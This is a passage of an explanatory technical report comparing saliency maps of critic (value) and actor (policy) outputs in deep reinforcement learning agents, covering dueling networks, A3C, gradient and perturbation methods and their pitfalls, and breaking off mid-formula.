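# Saliency maps of critic outputs compared with actor outputs in deep reinforcement learning

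## Actors, critics and saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay on a neural network's input that shows how strongly one of the network's outputs depends on each part of that input. Researchers first used saliency maps on image classifiers, where the output is a score for a label, and later on agents that learn to play video games from the screen. Many of these agents have an actor, which outputs the probabilities of the possible actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The actor's and critic's saliency maps can look quite different for the same screen.

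In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) drew two saliency maps over frames of the Atari game Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at the aliens above. The actor's map, in blue, showed which pixels affected the agent's next action, and the critic's map, in red, showed which affected the reward it expected. One network produced both outputs from the same pixels. In one frame, blue marked an alien that the agent was starting to aim at, while red marked one lower down that it had just destroyed. Later, as the agent fired at the new target, the target was red as well.

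### What the two outputs estimate

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward. At each time step t, it receives a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and gets a reward rₜ, which in Atari is the change in the game score. The state is usually the last few frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The agent's policy π is its rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

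The actor does not produce these probabilities directly. Its last layer gives one raw score per action, the logit z(s,a), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

π(a|s) = exp z(s,a) / Σ_b exp z(s,b)

where b runs over all the available actions. Suppose the actions are left, right and fire, with logits 0, 0 and 0.69. The exponentials are 1, 1 and (nearly) 2, so the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Adding 10 to every logit would leave them exactly as they were, since the extra factor cancels. Only the differences between logits affect behaviour, which matters below for maps built on raw logits.

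The critic estimates the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Greydanus and colleagues set the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.99. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, so the critic's target depends on rewards well beyond the current frame.

Three quantities follow from the return. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them as follows, with E for the expected value:

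Q(s,a) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, π]

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The state value, V(s), is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. The advantage, A(s,a), is how much better action a is than that average. (Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives V and Q the same meanings, so the vocabulary has held still for a decade.)

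In the same example, suppose the Q-values of left, right and fire are 4, 4 and 7. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, V is 5.5 and the advantages are −1.5, −1.5 and +1.5. The average of the advantages, weighted by the same probabilities, is always zero. Advantages show which action is better from the agent's current position, but not whether that position is good or bad.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) plotted the predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked when the agent's torpedo was about to hit it and earn points, and fell back to roughly where it had started once the enemy was gone. The enemy's appearance raised the predicted value because enemies were mostly a source of points for this agent.

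### Networks with an actor and networks without one

That Seaquest agent had no actor. It was a deep Q-network (DQN), whose output layer has one unit for the Q-value of each action (between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game). The agent usually takes the action with the largest Q-value and occasionally takes a random one. Strictly, a DQN estimates the return under the best possible policy rather than the agent's current one, but its output still serves as a critic. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls such methods critic-only because they contain no explicit representation of a policy.

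A plain DQN therefore can't be used to compare actor and critic maps, because it has only a critic. The nearest substitute is the dueling network of Wang and colleagues, a Q-network that computes V and the advantages in two separate branches and then adds them. Both branches are critic outputs as this report uses the term, but the advantage branch alone determines which action has the largest Q-value, so its map can be used, with some care, in place of an actor map.

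An actor-critic agent has both an actor output and a critic output. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known early design for Atari, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Its critic estimates V, and the actor's training depends on that estimate. After the agent acts, the algorithm compares the reward that followed with what the critic had predicted. The difference is an estimate of the advantage. The algorithm makes the action more probable in that state if the result was better than predicted, and less probable if it was worse. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent, which seems right. An A3C agent's critic never picks an action, so the agent would play exactly as before if the critic were deleted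 after training.

For A3C, Mnih and colleagues typically used a convolutional network with a softmax output for the policy and a single linear output for the value function V. The two outputs shared all earlier layers, known as the shared trunk. Other implementations give the actor and critic separate networks, but sharing remains normal practice. For example, in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) train agents with PPO, a later actor-critic algorithm, using an image encoder shared by the actor and critic.

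A shared trunk limits how much the actor's and critic's maps can differ. If the trunk discards some detail of the frame, neither output can depend on it. Where only the final output layers are separate, as in A3C, any difference between the maps comes from how each output weights the same features. With separate networks, the actor and critic may have learned to detect entirely different features.

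### A map belongs to one output

A saliency map shows how much one chosen number that the network computes depends on each pixel or region of a given input. Choosing a different number changes the map, even when the frame and the network stay the same. A frame therefore has more than one saliency map, although people commonly speak of "the agent's saliency map". There are two main ways to make one.

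Gradient saliency maps use the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but very close to one particular image it behaves approximately like one, with the derivatives of the score as the weights. A single backward pass computes all of them, so the method is fast. Pixels with large derivatives are those where the smallest change would move the score most, but such changes need not resemble anything that could occur in a game. Greydanus and colleagues point out that shifting an image along its gradient tends to produce unrealistic images, and they found the resulting maps hard to read.

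To make a perturbation map, one alters a region of the image, runs the network again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the frame. In image classification, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering parts of the picture. If a classifier detects robins, hiding the robin should change its output and hiding the branch beside it should not. This method requires many runs of the network per frame, whereas a gradient requires one backward pass. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden region. A grey square removes the robin but adds edges and a colour of its own, which might increase a classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. For this reason, Greydanus and colleagues blurred each region instead of covering it.

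Either method works on any of the network's outputs, or on a number computed from them. These are the main candidates:

| Output | Question that its map addresses |
|---|---|
| V(s) | Which pixels bear on how much reward the agent can expect from here? |
| One Q-value, Q(s,a) | Which bear on the reward to expect if the agent takes action a now? |
| An advantage, A(s,a) | Which bear on how much better a is than the policy's average? |
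| One logit, z(s,a) | Which bear on the actor's raw score for a? |
| The whole logit vector | Which bear on the actor's raw scores for any of the actions? |
| A difference, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) | Which bear on how far a beats b in expected reward? |

The last row gives a contrast map, in which b is the foil, the alternative that one compares with the chosen action.

Because Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), a saliency map of a single Q-value mixes what makes the situation good with what makes the action good, without distinguishing the two. Such maps are still in use. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, takes the gradient of a Q-value, keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and uses the result to guide what its encoder learns. That may be adequate for training an encoder, but it would be a weak explanation of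 why an agent went left.

Unlike the other outputs, the whole logit vector contains several numbers, which must be reduced to one to make a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues did this by summing the squared changes in the logits. They used logits because these gave sharper maps than the softmax probabilities did. However, because the softmax cancels uniform shifts, as described earlier, a region that raises every logit by the same amount will look salient even though it has no effect on what the agent does. Trumpp and colleagues took the gradient of the logarithm of an action's probability, which a uniform shift doesn't change. That quantity also depends on the logits of all the other actions, so the result isn't a map of one logit either, and "actor maps" in different papers can show different quantities.

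### Where the reported contrast comes from

Critic maps are usually described as more diffuse than actor maps, covering more of the screen, and more forward-looking, highlighting things that will matter later. Both claims are somewhat intuitive because the critic's target is a sum of future rewards, but they come mostly from people looking at example frames.

Wang and colleagues illustrated the value and advantage maps of their dueling network with two time steps of a driving game. Greydanus and colleagues watched saliency videos of three episodes and noted what stood out, which they call a qualitative investigation. This kind of analysis was common. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Only 3 of the 46 claims were supported by additional or more direct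 experimental evidence. The claims concern saliency maps in general, not the contrast between actor and critic, but there is no obvious reason to think claims about that contrast were tested more carefully. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field and identifies only two earlier studies that had moved toward systematic, quantitative analysis.

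Trumpp and colleagues are a recent exception in that they counted pixels. In the shooting game Starpilot, they measured the share of each frame with a gradient below a fixed threshold, for both the critic's V and the actor, averaged over five full episodes. The critic's maps were diffuse at every image resolution they tried. The actor's maps became more concentrated at higher resolutions in one of their two network designs but stayed diffuse in the other. So actors can have diffuse maps too, even in the one game where someone has counted, and counting pixels does not show whether a map highlights things that will matter later.

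## Computing gradient maps of the value and advantage outputs

The steps for making a gradient map are the same for an actor as for a critic:

1. Run the network on the current state and choose one number to explain, such as V(s) or the logit of the action taken.
2. Backpropagate from that number to the pixels. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes derivatives during training. Here the derivatives are with respect to the input rather than the weights, one for each pixel of each frame in the state.
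3. Take absolute values, so that a pixel counts as salient whether brightening it would raise the output or lower it.
4. Rescale the numbers for display and lay them over the frame.

Atrey and colleagues call this Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives, and credit Wang and colleagues with bringing it to deep reinforcement learning. Wang's group put the greyscale frame in the green and blue channels of a colour image and the map in the red channel, so salient pixels look red.

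The rescaling in step 4 can change what a viewer concludes. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found that highlights in game videos flashed when each frame was rescaled separately, while rescaling over the whole video made transitions smoother and states the agent had rarely visited fainter. A map rescaled to its own maximum always has a bright spot somewhere, even if the output hardly depends on anything in the frame, so calling a map blank only makes sense if several frames share one scale.

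### The dueling network and the Enduro maps

The dueling network's value and advantage streams share convolutional layers that detect patterns in the frames. Each stream then has its own hidden layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs a single number, V(s), and the advantage stream outputs one number per action, A(s,a).

Simply adding the two to get Q(s,a) would not pin them down. One could add 10 to V and subtract 10 from every advantage without changing any Q-value, so V might not end up estimating the state value at all. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the average advantage:

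Q(s,a) = V(s) + [A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(s,b)]

where n is the number of actions. They also considered subtracting the largest advantage, which would make V(s) equal to the Q-value of the best action, but they preferred the average because it makes training more stable.

Wang and colleagues mapped V and the advantage of the best action at two example time steps from the driving game Enduro. At the first, with no cars in front, the value map highlighted the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed very little, which they attributed to the choice of action being practically irrelevant on an empty road. At the second, a car was immediately in front, and the advantage map highlighted it.

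It's an appealing pair of pictures, and the explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues measured nothing in them.

### What the two streams estimate

The names of the streams are also slightly misleading. If one averages both sides of the formula over all the actions, the part in square brackets averages to zero, which leaves

V(s) = (1/n) Σ_a Q(s,a)

So the value stream outputs the unweighted average of the Q-values, not the value of the agent's policy. With the earlier Q-values of 4, 4 and 7, it would output 5, whereas an agent that always takes the best action can expect 7.

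Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe V and A as "off-target by a constant". The offset is constant across actions but changes from one state to the next, so it has its own gradient, and the gradient of the value stream differs from the gradient of the greedy policy's value.

For example, suppose an agent can steer left, steer right or drive straight on, and there is a car ahead. If the car comes closer, the Q-value of driving straight on might fall by 3 while the other two stay the same. The value stream's output, which is the average of the three, then falls by 1, even though the expected reward of an agent that was going to steer anyway hasn't changed. A value-stream map can therefore highlight objects that matter only to actions the agent would never take. Enduro has nine actions, and averaging over them could make the map more diffuse than a map of the agent's expected reward.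 Differentiating the largest Q-value instead would avoid this.

The advantage stream's raw outputs may contain a component that is the same for every action, which the subtraction removes before it can reach any Q-value. Training adjusts the network only through the Q-values, so it doesn't directly limit the size of this component. A gradient map of a raw advantage still includes the component's dependence on the pixels, so it could highlight pixels that have no effect on the agent's choices. Even a small common component could dominate the map, because the differences between actions are often tiny. In Seaquest, the best two Q-values differed by about 0.04 on average, when the state value was about 15.

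It isn't entirely clear which version Wang and colleagues differentiated. Their formula for the map uses a symbol, Â, that they never define. Their introduction mentions the derivatives of the trained "value and advantage streams", and the subtraction happens after the streams, so they probably used the raw version. The nearly blank map of the empty road suggests that the common component was small in at least that frame. Anyone repeating the experiment can remove the doubt by subtracting the average before differentiating. The map then shows which pixels affect how far the best action's Q-value exceeds the average one. (With the textbook definition of the advantage there would be nothing to draw, because the best action's advantage under a greedy policy is zero in every state, and so is its gradient.)

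### Saturation, noise and two alternatives

Even when the output is the right one, its gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the frame. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows what this can miss, using a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no importance, even though the output is 1 only because x is large. A critic could have the same problem, called saturation, with an oxygen gauge if its estimate were flat while the gauge was fairly full and fell only when the gauge was low.

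Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output, i is one pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the exact change in the output. In general, the importances of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), so for a critic one can read them as amounts of expected reward. The method requires between 20 and 300 gradient computations per frame instead of one.

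The baseline is harder to choose for a game than for a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, because it contains no object and its scores are near zero. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an all-zero input for their game-playing agents and concluded that it had no real meaning there. A critic's estimate for a black screen also may not be near zero.

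The formula also assigns zero importance to any pixel that equals its baseline value, whatever its gradient. With a black baseline, the empty black space that a ball is about to enter can never be salient, which is a problem for anyone studying whether critics are forward-looking.

Plain gradients are also noisy. SmoothGrad, another variant that Chen and colleagues tested, averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) goes further and gives up on individual pixels. It uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are small grids that record where in the frame each learned pattern occurs. For the logit of an action, the calculation is

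wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂z(s,a)/∂Lₖ(i,j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Lₖ)

where Lₖ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it. The weight wₖ is the average effect of that feature map on the logit. The method then adds up the feature maps according to their weights, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the frame. Replacing z(s,a) with V(s) gives a critic map. As Saulières notes, none of this requires changing or retraining the network.

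The averaging removes noise, but the grid is coarse. With the convolutional layers that Wang and colleagues used and an 84 by 84 pixel frame, the last layer has only 7 by 7 cells, each about 12 pixels across. At that resolution, it would be hard to see whether one map is more concentrated than another. The ReLU also causes a problem for critics because it keeps only regions that raise the output. If an approaching enemy lowers V(s), a Grad-CAM map of V(s) may omit the enemy, whereas a map of absolute gradients would show it.

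None of these methods fully avoids the problem raised by Greydanus and colleagues, that gradients point towards unrealistic images. The dimmed frames on the path from a black screen to a game frame never occur in the game, and neither do noisy frames. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why both methods did relatively poorly in their tests.

### Results on game-playing agents

Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, made gradient maps of the actor and critic outputs of an A3C agent in the first-person shooter Doom. In a simple scenario with one stationary monster, both maps centred on the area around the monster, as one would expect when there is only one thing to see. The agent loses a point with every action until it kills the monster, so the monster's position affects both what to do and how much reward is left. The actor and critic maps can differ only when something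 matters for the reward but not for the next action. Sobh and Darwish, too, showed example frames and did not measure anything in the maps.

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied Grad-CAM to A3C agents in Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest. They replaced Grad-CAM's ReLU with a similar function that compresses negative totals instead of setting them to zero. They mapped only the actor's output and left the critic's to future work, noting that the same method would apply.

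Their results show that an actor map is not always about the next action. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the agent has three special torpedoes, which it fires with the "up" actions. One of the researchers played an episode without using the torpedoes, and they then gave the recorded frames to the agent. The map was concentrated on the torpedo display in the corner of the screen, even in frames where the agent chose an action that would not have fired one. (It chose some version of "up" in 219 of 300 frames.)

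Their Seaquest agent had never learned to surface for air, and the actor's map showed no strong response on the oxygen bar just before the agent suffocated. Rosynski and colleagues also had a Seaquest agent that never learned to surface, but theirs was a dueling network and they mapped its value stream too. The value stream had more gradients on the oxygen bar than the advantage stream did. This is consistent with the idea that a critic's output can depend on signs that the game is about to end even when the action outputs do not, but the evidence is only suggestive because the agents and methods were different.

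Rosynski and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison of gradient methods, partly to check the result of Wang and colleagues. They tried six methods on dueling networks and A3C agents in Breakout and Seaquest. They found plain gradients very noisy and poorly suited to debugging. The clearest maps came from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels. (Whether such maps reflect what the network learned or just the edges in the picture is disputed, and needs separate tests.)

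Using guided backpropagation, Rosynski and colleagues found that the two streams of the dueling networks differed in the expected direction. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the value map was stronger near the top of the wall. A ball that breaks through there bounces between the bricks and the ceiling and scores many points. The advantage map was slightly stronger on the paddle. In Seaquest, the value map of their best agent gave more weight to the display of rescued divers, who earn a bonus when the submarine surfaces. These examples support the forward-looking claim somewhat better than the Enduro frames, because they come from two more games. But Rosynski and colleagues judged these examples by eye, and some of the differences they describe are small.

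With A3C, the critic's gradients were visible straight away, but the actor's were so small that Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply them by 250 to see anything in Breakout. Saturation could be part of the reason if they differentiated the action probabilities. The derivative of a probability π with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π), which is only about 0.01 when π is 0.99. An actor map can then look empty because the agent is confident, even if the action depends on the frame.

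When Rosynski and colleagues used Grad-CAM on the same kind of agent in Seaquest, the difference largely disappeared, and both maps clearly highlighted the fish and the submarine. They usually applied Grad-CAM to the first convolutional layer, where it worked best. With a shared trunk, both outputs have the same feature maps at that layer, so similar maps are not surprising. The Grad-CAM maps were also often inverted, with the objects left blank, and the researchers found no visible link between what the maps highlighted and which action the agent took.

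Mapping the outputs separately helped find bugs. One dueling agent was scoring over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so nothing seemed wrong, but its value-stream gradients were strong but chaotic. This led to the discovery of two programming errors: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the network merged the two streams.

Chen and colleagues scored saliency methods instead of judging their maps by eye. They used each method to find the action that each object on the screen most strongly supported. They then took a vote across the objects within a certain distance and counted how often the result matched the agent's choice. In Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout, hiding one object at a time predicted the agent's choice better than plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad in most cases. This is evidence against relying on gradient maps to explain actions, but it does not test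 maps of V(s), because V(s) is not specific to any action.

### Training with masks from the critic's gradient

More recently, researchers have used gradient maps of the critic as part of training. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that would ignore irrelevant backgrounds. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the joint movements of a simulated robot, whose critic estimates Q(s,a). At each update, they compute a map of Q(s,a) by guided backpropagation and keep only the highest-ranked pixels, which gives a mask M. They add two terms to the training objective. One of them, the consistency loss, penalises the critic if its estimate changes when the mask hides the rest of the frame:

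L = E[(Q(s,a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The other trains the network to predict the mask from an altered version of the frame, in which a random photograph is blended with the original.

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five tasks against a fixed background and then tested them with videos in its place. In the hard version, the videos also replaced the ground and the shadows. Average scores over the five tasks were as follows:

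| Training method | Original background | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SAC with both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The full method scored 60% higher on the hard videos than the best competing method, which averaged 468. These large gains are stronger evidence of better play than of accurate maps. The comparison includes no agent trained with random masks or with masks from the actor, so it cannot show that the critic's gradient identifies the right pixels. Some of the benefit of mask prediction may come from training on altered frames. SODA, a competing method that used the same alterations but predicted something other than a mask, averaged 430 on the hard videos, slightly more than mask prediction alone.

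Bertoin and colleagues also show that their agents' maps are sharper, with less saliency on the background. But the consistency loss trains the critic to depend only on the pixels in the mask, so sharper maps are expected if the training worked. They don't show whether the map of a critic trained without such a loss is accurate.

A 2026 version of the idea applies to unsupervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns from recordings without rewards and only later receives a task. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* describes SRCP, a method that uses the mask to train an image encoder. The network must predict the next state from the masked frame and an action, and predict the action from the masked frame and the next state. SRCP scored on average 13% higher than the best earlier method with a simulated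 walker and 33% higher with a four-legged robot. These gains also reflect a new kind of policy, so they overstate what the masks contributed.

A separate experiment with the walker isolates the effect of the masks better by varying the weight of the two masked predictions. The average score was 341 with a weight of 0, 439 with 0.5, and 396 with 1. Removing the whole encoder-training step, including the predictions from unmasked frames, gave 345, so nearly all the benefit for the walker came from the masked predictions. But for a simulated cheetah, removing the whole step made almost no difference (600 against 602). Like the experiment by Bertoin and colleagues, this one varies how strongly the mask affects training but not where the mask comes from, so a different way of choosing pixels might have worked just as well.

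## Computing perturbation maps for both outputs of an Atari agent

The blue and red maps of Space Invaders described at the start are perturbation maps. Greydanus and colleagues made them by blurring one small region of the frame at a time.

### The agent and the algorithm

Their A3C agents receive one greyscale frame at a time, cropped and shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1. The frame passes through four convolutional layers, each of which has 32 filters and halves the width and height, leaving 32 grids of 5 by 5 cells. These 800 numbers go into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer that carries information over from earlier frames, so the agent doesn't need several frames as input. The LSTM outputs a hidden vector of 256 numbers. The logits and V are each a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant.

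The procedure for one frame is:

1. Run the network on the original frame I and keep the logits z and the value V.
2. Make a copy A of the frame and apply a Gaussian blur of width 3 to all of it.
3. Choose a location (i,j) and build a mask M, a grid of weights that is highest at (i,j) and falls off around it like a Gaussian with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels).
4. Mix the original and the blurred copy pixel by pixel: Φ(I,i,j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.
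5. Run the network on the mixed image, with the same memory as before, to get new logits z′ and a new value V′. Then calculate the two scores for this location:

   S_actor = ½ Σ_a [z(s,a) − z′(s,a)]²

   S_critic = ½ (V − V′)²

6. Move five pixels along and repeat until the scores cover the frame. Enlarge each grid of scores to the size of the frame and add it to one colour channel.

Sampling every fifth pixel in each direction gives 16 × 16 = 256 locations, so each frame takes 256 forward passes plus one for the original. Each pass produces both the logits and V, so the same passes can serve both maps. xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a notebook that reproduces the method with an open-source library, shares the passes in this way. In their own notebook, Greydanus and colleagues call the scoring function separately for each map, which is slower but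 shouldn't change the result. Even with shared passes, the three episodes they studied, of 2,000 frames each, would take about 1.5 million passes. The amount of computation is one reason why *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* relies mainly on a backpropagation-based method and uses perturbation maps as a check.

Anyone reproducing the method has to settle the width of the blur and the scale of the mask. In a 2017 workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues call the blur's value of 3 a variance, which would make its standard deviation only 1.7 pixels, whereas the xaitk-saliency code uses 3 as the standard deviation. A Gaussian probability density with a variance of 25 peaks at about 0.006, so using it directly as the mask would leave the frame practically unchanged. The mask's weights have to be scaled up until the largest is close to 1.

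### One hidden vector behind both maps

Because both outputs are weighted sums of the same hidden vector, one can work out exactly how the two maps are related. Let h be the hidden vector for the original frame, h′ the one for the blurred frame, and Δh = h′ − h. Let W be the actor's table of weights, with one row per action, and w the critic's single row. The constants cancel, which leaves

z′ − z = W Δh and V′ − V = w · Δh

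and therefore

S_actor = ½ ‖W Δh‖² and S_critic = ½ (w · Δh)²

So the two maps differ only in which parts of Δh the weights W and w select. The critic's score depends on Δh along a single direction in the 256-dimensional hidden space, and the actor's score depends on Δh along at most one direction per action. With six actions, the hidden vector can change in at least 249 independent directions without affecting either output.

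A shared trunk doesn't force the maps to look alike, though. Suppose the hidden vector had only two numbers, with V equal to twice the first, the logit for "left" equal to the second, and the logit for "right" equal to minus the second. If blurring some bricks lowers the first number by 0.5, the critic's score is 0.5 and the actor's is 0. If blurring the ball lowers the second number by 0.5, the critic's score is 0 and the actor's is 0.25. The two maps would then have nothing in common. In a real network, most blurs probably change both outputs to some degree, so one would expect partial overlap. (The scores are also in different units, squared reward and squared logits, so equal brightness doesn't mean equal importance.)

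None of this holds when the actor and critic have separate networks, because there are then two hidden vectors.

### The common shift in the actor's score

The actor's score also counts changes that are the same for every logit, which the softmax cancels. If a blur raises all six logits by 0.5, the score is ½ × 6 × 0.5² = 0.75, although the policy is unchanged.

To separate this common shift from the rest, let Δz(a) be the change in the logit of action a, and m the average change over all n actions. Then

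½ Σ_a Δz(a)² = ½ n m² + ½ Σ_a [Δz(a) − m]²

The first term on the right is the common shift. The second is what remains after subtracting the average change from each logit, and it is zero only if the policy stays the same. Using the second term alone corrects for the common shift and requires one extra line of code and no extra passes through the network.

The difference can be large. Here are two blurs for an agent whose six actions start out equally probable:

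| Effect of the blur | Original score | Corrected score | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six logits rise by 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | None |
| One logit rises by 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.104 | That action's probability rises from 0.17 to 0.25 |

On the original map, the region that doesn't affect the policy would be six times as salient as the region that does. Greydanus and colleagues don't report how large the common shift was in their agents. There is little reason to expect training to keep it small, because the actor's objective depends on the logits only through the probabilities. The raw advantages of a dueling network have the same problem.

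Even the corrected score gives every action's logit the same weight, however unlikely the action. Suppose a blur raises the logit of a very unlikely action from 8 below the top logit to 6 below it. The action's probability rises from about 0.0003 to 0.0025, which would hardly ever change what the agent does, yet this blur scores much higher than either blur in the table. One could instead score the change in the log-probability of the chosen action, which Trumpp and colleagues differentiated. This score ignores shifts common to all logits and gives little weight to unlikely actions, but it barely changes when the chosen action's probability is already close to 1.

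*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports a related weakness in the same score when applied to DQN agents. Replacing the output layer's weights with random ones changed the maps relatively little, although those weights determine which action the agent takes. Filling the regions with black instead of blurring them made little difference, but the maps became much more dependent on the weights when the score used only the chosen action. The algebra above suggests that this is because a sum of squares over several outputs tends to follow the overall size of Δh, whatever the weights are, while a single output depends on Δh in only one direction.

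For a DQN, the common shift is also meaningful, because a blur that lowers every Q-value by the same amount lowers the value of the state. The Q-values of different actions are often very close together, so a map of the DQN's uncorrected score may be mostly a critic map, even if it was meant to explain the agent's action.

### What to put in the region

Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding uncertainty about where things are. In Pong, it spreads out the ball's pixels, so the policy has less exact information about the ball's position. But it nearly erases very small objects, since a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 leaves a single bright pixel with less than 2% of its brightness. The blur has no effect in the middle of a large uniform area, because averaging identical pixels gives the same value.

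Blur perturbation can miss evidence for the claim that critics are forward-looking. A patch of empty space that a ball is about to enter scores zero if nothing is close enough to blur into it, even if the critic's estimate depends on the space being empty. Integrated gradients with a black baseline have the same limitation. Testing whether empty space matters would require putting something in it.

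Huber and colleagues point out that black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch acts much like deleting whatever it covers. On a coloured background it would instead add a new dark object, as a grey patch does on a black background. They found that maps made with black patches did best in tests that also hid pixels in black, whereas maps made with blurring or grey patches did best in tests that hid pixels with random noise. A map therefore shows sensitivity to one kind of change, and a region that looks unimportant under a blur might matter under another fill.

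Blurring can add information as well as remove it. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) studied agents that controlled simulated robot arms, and some appeared to mistake the blurred patch for the target. A high score then means that a false target at that location would affect the agent's output, not that the agent was using what was there before. Dai and colleagues instead replaced each region with the same region from the average of many recorded frames.

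An average image suits a fixed camera and a mostly static scene. It would work less well for Breakout, where averaging over a whole game would produce a half-faded wall that never appears on screen. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce saliency maps for game-playing agents. They compared several fills for this method and got the best results with the game's background. Where the background is known, it is probably the most natural choice, since a frame with one enemy missing could often occur in the game. Removing the player's own ship, however, usually creates a frame that could not occur, and the critic's estimate for that frame may be a poor guide to its estimates in ordinary play.

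### Region size and object masks

The mask limits how concentrated a map can be. Suppose the agent depends only on a ball one pixel wide, and the output changes in proportion to the mask's weight at that pixel. If one patch is centred on the ball, the four patches next to it will score 37% as high as the central one, and the diagonal ones 14%. The map will therefore show the ball as a spot several patches wide. Both maps use the same mask, so this blurring can't by itself make the critic's map more diffuse than the actor's, but it can hide small differences between them.

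A narrower mask would give finer detail but might miss large objects, because most of each object would stay visible. Researchers often adjust such settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, but Huber and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee that the maps match how the agent works. They searched 4,918 combinations of settings across several methods and kept those that did best in a numerical test. No method did well in all versions of the test.

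Changing one region at a time misses joint effects, whatever the region's size, as Zuo and colleagues point out. Suppose a critic's estimate falls only when two shields are both gone. Blurring either shield alone doesn't change the estimate, so neither is salient, even though together they matter a great deal.

Instead of using patches of a fixed size, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hid whole objects. They painted over one object at a time with the background colour and gave it the score

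w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

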